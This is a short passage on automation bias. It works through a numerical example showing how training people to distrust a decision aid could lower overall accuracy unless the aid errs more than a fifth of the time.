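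Warnings can also do harm if they make people reject good advice. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports that people responded correctly to 88.7% of events with a properly working aid and 83.7% without one. Suppose a course on automation bias raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the aid was wrong, but made people so suspicious that they lost this five-point benefit when it was right. If the aid were wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, people would make two more correct decisions in those 10 cases and 4.5 fewer in the other 90. The course would improve overall accuracy only if the aid were wrong more than a fifth of the time.
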